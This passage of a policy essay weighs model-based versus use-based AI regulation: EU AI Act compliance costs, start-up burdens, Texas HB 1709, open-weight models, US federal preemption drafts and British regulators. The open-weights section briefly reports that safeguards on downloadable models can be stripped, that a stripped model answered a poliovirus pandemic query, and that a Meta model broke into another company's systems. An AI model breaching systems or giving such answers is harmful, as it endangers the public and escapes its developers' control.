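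The device study gives lawmakers a reason to be cautious about protecting developers from lawsuits if they pass the required tests. Such protection would reward a company for passing and remove much of its reason to keep looking for risks. Rogers's results suggest that this could reduce safety research on the triage assistant, whose victims can sue. The concern matters less for catastrophes, where liability is already a weak incentive.

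It will take years to see how the AI laws affect research. After the FDA moved devices out of its strictest class, applications to sell them jumped at once, but patents rose only gradually as new research projects produced results. Europe's duties for general-purpose models are 16 months old and California's are 11 months old. Figures for 2025 and 2026 on safety budgets, staff, publications or the number of evaluators could therefore show how much work is going on, but would be very weak evidence of whether the laws caused it. Budgets and staff numbers are also easy to inflate, because a company can count the people who fill in compliance forms as safety researchers. A better sign would be a test that one developer invented to satisfy a regulator and other developers adopted.

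## Who bears the cost and which government makes the rules

The costs of the AI laws appear sooner than any effect on research, and what triggers a rule largely determines who pays first. Under a model-based rule, the developers of the most advanced models pay first. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such developers in the United States. Under a use-based rule, the first to pay is every business that puts AI to a listed use, including the triage supplier and perhaps its hospital. Either group can pass on some of the cost by raising prices, so hospitals may pay more under both kinds of rule.

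### What the official estimates leave out

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance with the high-risk duties to cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) equates this to at most 4% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI, and adds another 2% to 5% for verification. The estimate assumes that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk.

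Suppose the triage supplier spends €1 million developing its assistant. At those percentages, the duties would cost it roughly €60,000 to €100,000. That estimate excludes the quality management system, the internal procedures a provider must have for designing, testing and correcting its product. Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), by the researchers who did the cost study for the Commission, puts a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for maintenance. A supplier without one could therefore spend €250,000 to €430,000 before its first sale, although its next product could use the same system.

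The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually argues for lighter rules on technology, put the cost to Europe's economy at more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that the Center had probably calculated this as 17% of all investment in AI, although the CEPS study expected only about 10% of systems to bear the cost. Correcting this reduces the total to roughly €3 billion. The 17% figure is also too high for any company that already does some of the required work, such as checking accuracy. CEPS was defending its own study, but it is right on both points. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, said the debate depends on how many systems count as high-risk. Nobody will know that number until the duties begin.

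The first estimate, that the high-risk duties would cost €100 million to €500 million, may have been too low. The European Commission's later proposal to simplify the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), projected savings of €297 million to €433 million. Simplification seems unlikely to save that much if the first estimate was right. The comparison is rough, because the savings also include those of public authorities and may cover more years.

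No comparable official estimate seems to exist for the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. If complying with them cost each large developer $10 million a year, a company just above the $500 million revenue floor would spend about 2% of its revenue, and ten such companies would together spend $100 million a year. The true extra cost is probably lower for the leading developers, which were already doing most of the testing.

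### Start-ups and high thresholds

Perault argues that rules for models shut out start-ups. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a start-up already struggles to afford computing power and skilled staff. If the law adds to those costs, he expects fewer companies to build models and consumers to have less choice. His employer, a16z, invests in start-ups, so it has money at stake.

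The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point about their spending trigger, and the same reasoning applies to California's revenue floor. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would not normally count as a frontier developer. The reply is less convincing in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower and there is no revenue floor. The rules can also affect an exempt start-up indirectly if it relies on a model whose developer has to comply.

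The start-up argument is stronger against Europe's rules for uses than against rules for models. The triage supplier is the kind of company Perault wants to protect, and it would pay much the same for a quality management system as a company a hundred times its size. The Commission chose in 2021 not to exempt small suppliers. It reasoned that software from a tiny company can affect millions of people, and that an exemption would undermine trust in AI.

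The German AI Association (2026), which represents AI companies, complains that the EU's implementation of the Act has placed disproportionate burdens on start-ups and smaller firms. It cites projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as evidence of the problem's size, but that figure is more than ten times the savings the Commission estimates from the AI changes, and it probably covers the Commission's whole package of digital reforms. Perault's proposal avoids these costs only because it is a conduct rule that requires no tests.

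### Ordinary employers and the Texas bill

Ball and Ramakrishnan use Texas's HB 1709 to argue that a rule for uses can be much more burdensome than a rule for models. Under the bill, even an employer that used a chatbot to help draft a job description might have needed an impact assessment, and would have had to answer technical questions about the chatbot that experts might struggle with. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework.

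If 10,000 employers each spent $5,000 a year on this paperwork, the total would be $50 million, the same as ten frontier developers spending $5 million each. The employers' money would buy much less, because 10,000 short assessments by people who cannot examine the model would reveal little about it.

The larger loss may be the uses of AI that companies never try. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to avoid AI because of the paperwork, and others to let only senior managers decide where to use it. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies benefit from a new general-purpose technology mostly when many people experiment with it. Required assessments could discourage such experiments, since a clerk who finds a better way to handle invoices with a chatbot is unlikely to ask the legal department for an assessment first.

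The example of a job advertised on social media doesn't quite work because it describes a small business, and HB 1709 exempted small businesses. It still works for a company with 2,000 employees. A more important problem is that a very broad rule for uses is being compared with a very narrow rule for models. California's driverless car permits are also a rule for a use, and they burden only a few dozen companies. A law that required impact assessments from everyone who trained any model would burden thousands. HB 1709 is therefore good evidence against vague triggers, but weaker evidence against rules for uses in general.

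Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that impact assessments could be reasonable when an insurer or bank uses AI to decide on claims or loans. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell 2026) argues for rules in these sectors because frontier developers cannot manage all the risks alone and should not have to. Opponents of use-based rules have interests too. Ball took a job at the White House after writing the paper with Ramakrishnan. His current employer, OpenAI, would gain if businesses adopted AI more freely, although the spending trigger he proposed would cover the company.

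### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor later uses or withdraw released copies. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), concludes that the law should regulate risky applications rather than development. He compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or word processor, who can't guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. If creators were liable for every misuse, he argues, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. A February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum also argued for rules on use.

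Howard's argument is persuasive against making developers liable for everything a stranger might do with a model. It is much weaker against requiring tests, because release is a developer's last chance to find a danger and still keep the model out of circulation. After that, the only defences are outside the model, and there may be no good ones against the virus.

Open models also need a different test, because people can in some cases strip out their safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and got an answer, though it may not have worked. A developer planning to publish the weights should therefore remove the safeguards itself and measure what the model can do without them, since an attacker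 would use that version.

MacCarthy argues that the US government's voluntary review should include open models, and attributes their apparent exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. The version that broke into another company's systems was closed, but Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Meta could not recall those weights once they were published, so it would be odd to review 1.2 less strictly than the closed version.

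He also thinks governments could enforce a ban on a model that failed, because most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. That would probably keep a banned model out of ordinary businesses, but it would do less to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy. MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control, but unlike guns, which have to be manufactured, model weights can be copied at almost no cost.

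Few of the main participants want to ban open models altogether. Nvidia and Anthropic both oppose blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic's opposition is more notable because it competes with open models, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* proposes blocking a model's release only if safeguards in products and rules for their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The virus might meet that condition, but officials could hardly know that without testing the model before its release.

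In the United States, rules on publishing weights may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have treated computer source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and they would probably protect a description of a model's algorithm for the same reason. Weights may well get no protection, since nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. If a court did protect them, a law requiring official approval before publication would be especially vulnerable, because courts are very suspicious of restraints imposed before anyone has spoken. A duty to test a model and report the results would be easier to defend than a power to block its release.

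### A line between Washington and the states

American states have passed far more AI law than Congress. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, there were over 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law. Companies complain that they cannot follow dozens of different rules, and some members of Congress have tried to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

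The third attempt would divide power between the federal government and the states according to whether a rule covers models or uses. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how companies distribute, offer and use AI after deployment. They would also keep their general laws on matters such as civil rights, employment and privacy.

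The definition of "development" matters most for testing. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that the term includes evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it meets the relevant safety thresholds. A state therefore could not require a developer to test its model before release, though it could still require a hospital to check how a triage assistant performed on its patients.

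Many laws are hard to classify as rules for uses or rules for models. Bullock expects courts to consider what a law does as well as its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the suspension by banning the use of untested models. The table gives the likely results for some existing laws.

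| State or local rule | Likely result under the June draft |
|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Suspended, with similar federal duties in their place |
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Suspended |
| Texas's ban on developing AI in order to make illegal deepfakes | Suspended, in Bullock's view |
| Colorado's replacement law on automated decisions | Suspended, in Bullock's view |
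| Chatbot laws to protect children | Unclear if companies can comply only by changing how they train the model |
| New York City's audits of hiring software | Probably unaffected, because the duty falls on employers that use the software |

The federal duties might produce more checking of frontier models than the laws they would replace. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, each large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and again every six months. The auditor would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, a judgment Illinois does not clearly require. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock describes xAI's framework under California's law as "barebones", and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

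The draft would also give the government's testing centre, CAISI, $100 million a year to expand federal expertise. Bullock thinks this matters because only the federal government could seriously regulate frontier AI, and it cannot build up the staff it needs in a few months. But he finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate. A developer could perhaps hire the auditor, hand over its records and ignore the advice.

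Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far, yet thinks it would do more harm than good as written. His main worry is that states, which have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, would lose the chance to pass laws responding to new dangers in model development in 2027, 2028 and 2029. This is a strong objection, given how much changed in 2026 alone. Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission also rejected the draft, while the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

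In July the sponsors introduced the frontier rules separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The main bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in force, but in September Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the federal tests were strict, developers would lose little by complying with one set of rules. The danger is that an override could take effect at once while the federal tests arrive late or never.

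Europe divides the work similarly, with national authorities mostly supervising high-risk uses and the AI Office supervising the models. In 2021 the Commission expected each member state to need 1 to 25 full-time staff, or 27 to 675 across all 27. Its 2025 proposal would also move supervision of many systems built on general-purpose models to the AI Office. The Commission expected this and related tasks to take 53 staff.

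### Britain's sector regulators

Britain has no state governments to override, so its debate is about which regulator should act. The government relies on existing regulators to supervise AI where people use it, reasoning that these regulators understand their own sectors. But Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urges a government under Andy Burnham to keep that promise by requiring tests before models are deployed, in addition to the current system.

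Ritchie, who supports the Labour party and has written on British AI regulation, argues partly from cost. To get models that resist jailbreaks, Britain can place the requirement on the developers or on the thousands of companies that use their models. If 3,000 British suppliers each spent £20,000 testing the same model for jailbreak resistance, they would spend £60 million, mostly on repeating one another's work, and none of them could retrain the model. Even if the developer tested the model, each supplier would still have to test its own product, since its instructions or its connection to a database might create a new weakness.

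British taxpayers currently fund some of the testing, because the AI Security Institute gives developers what Ritchie calls a useful free service. But the institute cannot compel a company to submit a model or fix a problem. Ritchie suspects that developers may become less willing to take part as models grow more dangerous, because a written warning from the institute could help someone sue them for negligence.

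Some people fear that a regulator would make this worse, because companies would stop sharing their concerns with the institute if those concerns could lead to penalties. Ritchie proposes keeping the two bodies separate and strictly limiting what they tell each other. That would protect cooperation, but the regulator might have to repeat the institute's tests or act without knowing the results.

Britain's larger difficulty is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Britain could ban a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children even if other governments allowed it, but banning a model would not protect the country from a pandemic the model helped cause abroad, because the virus would cross the border. Ritchie hopes that British rules would give the country more influence in international negotiations. They may if developers value the British market enough to submit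 to the tests, but developers could also release their models there later than elsewhere.
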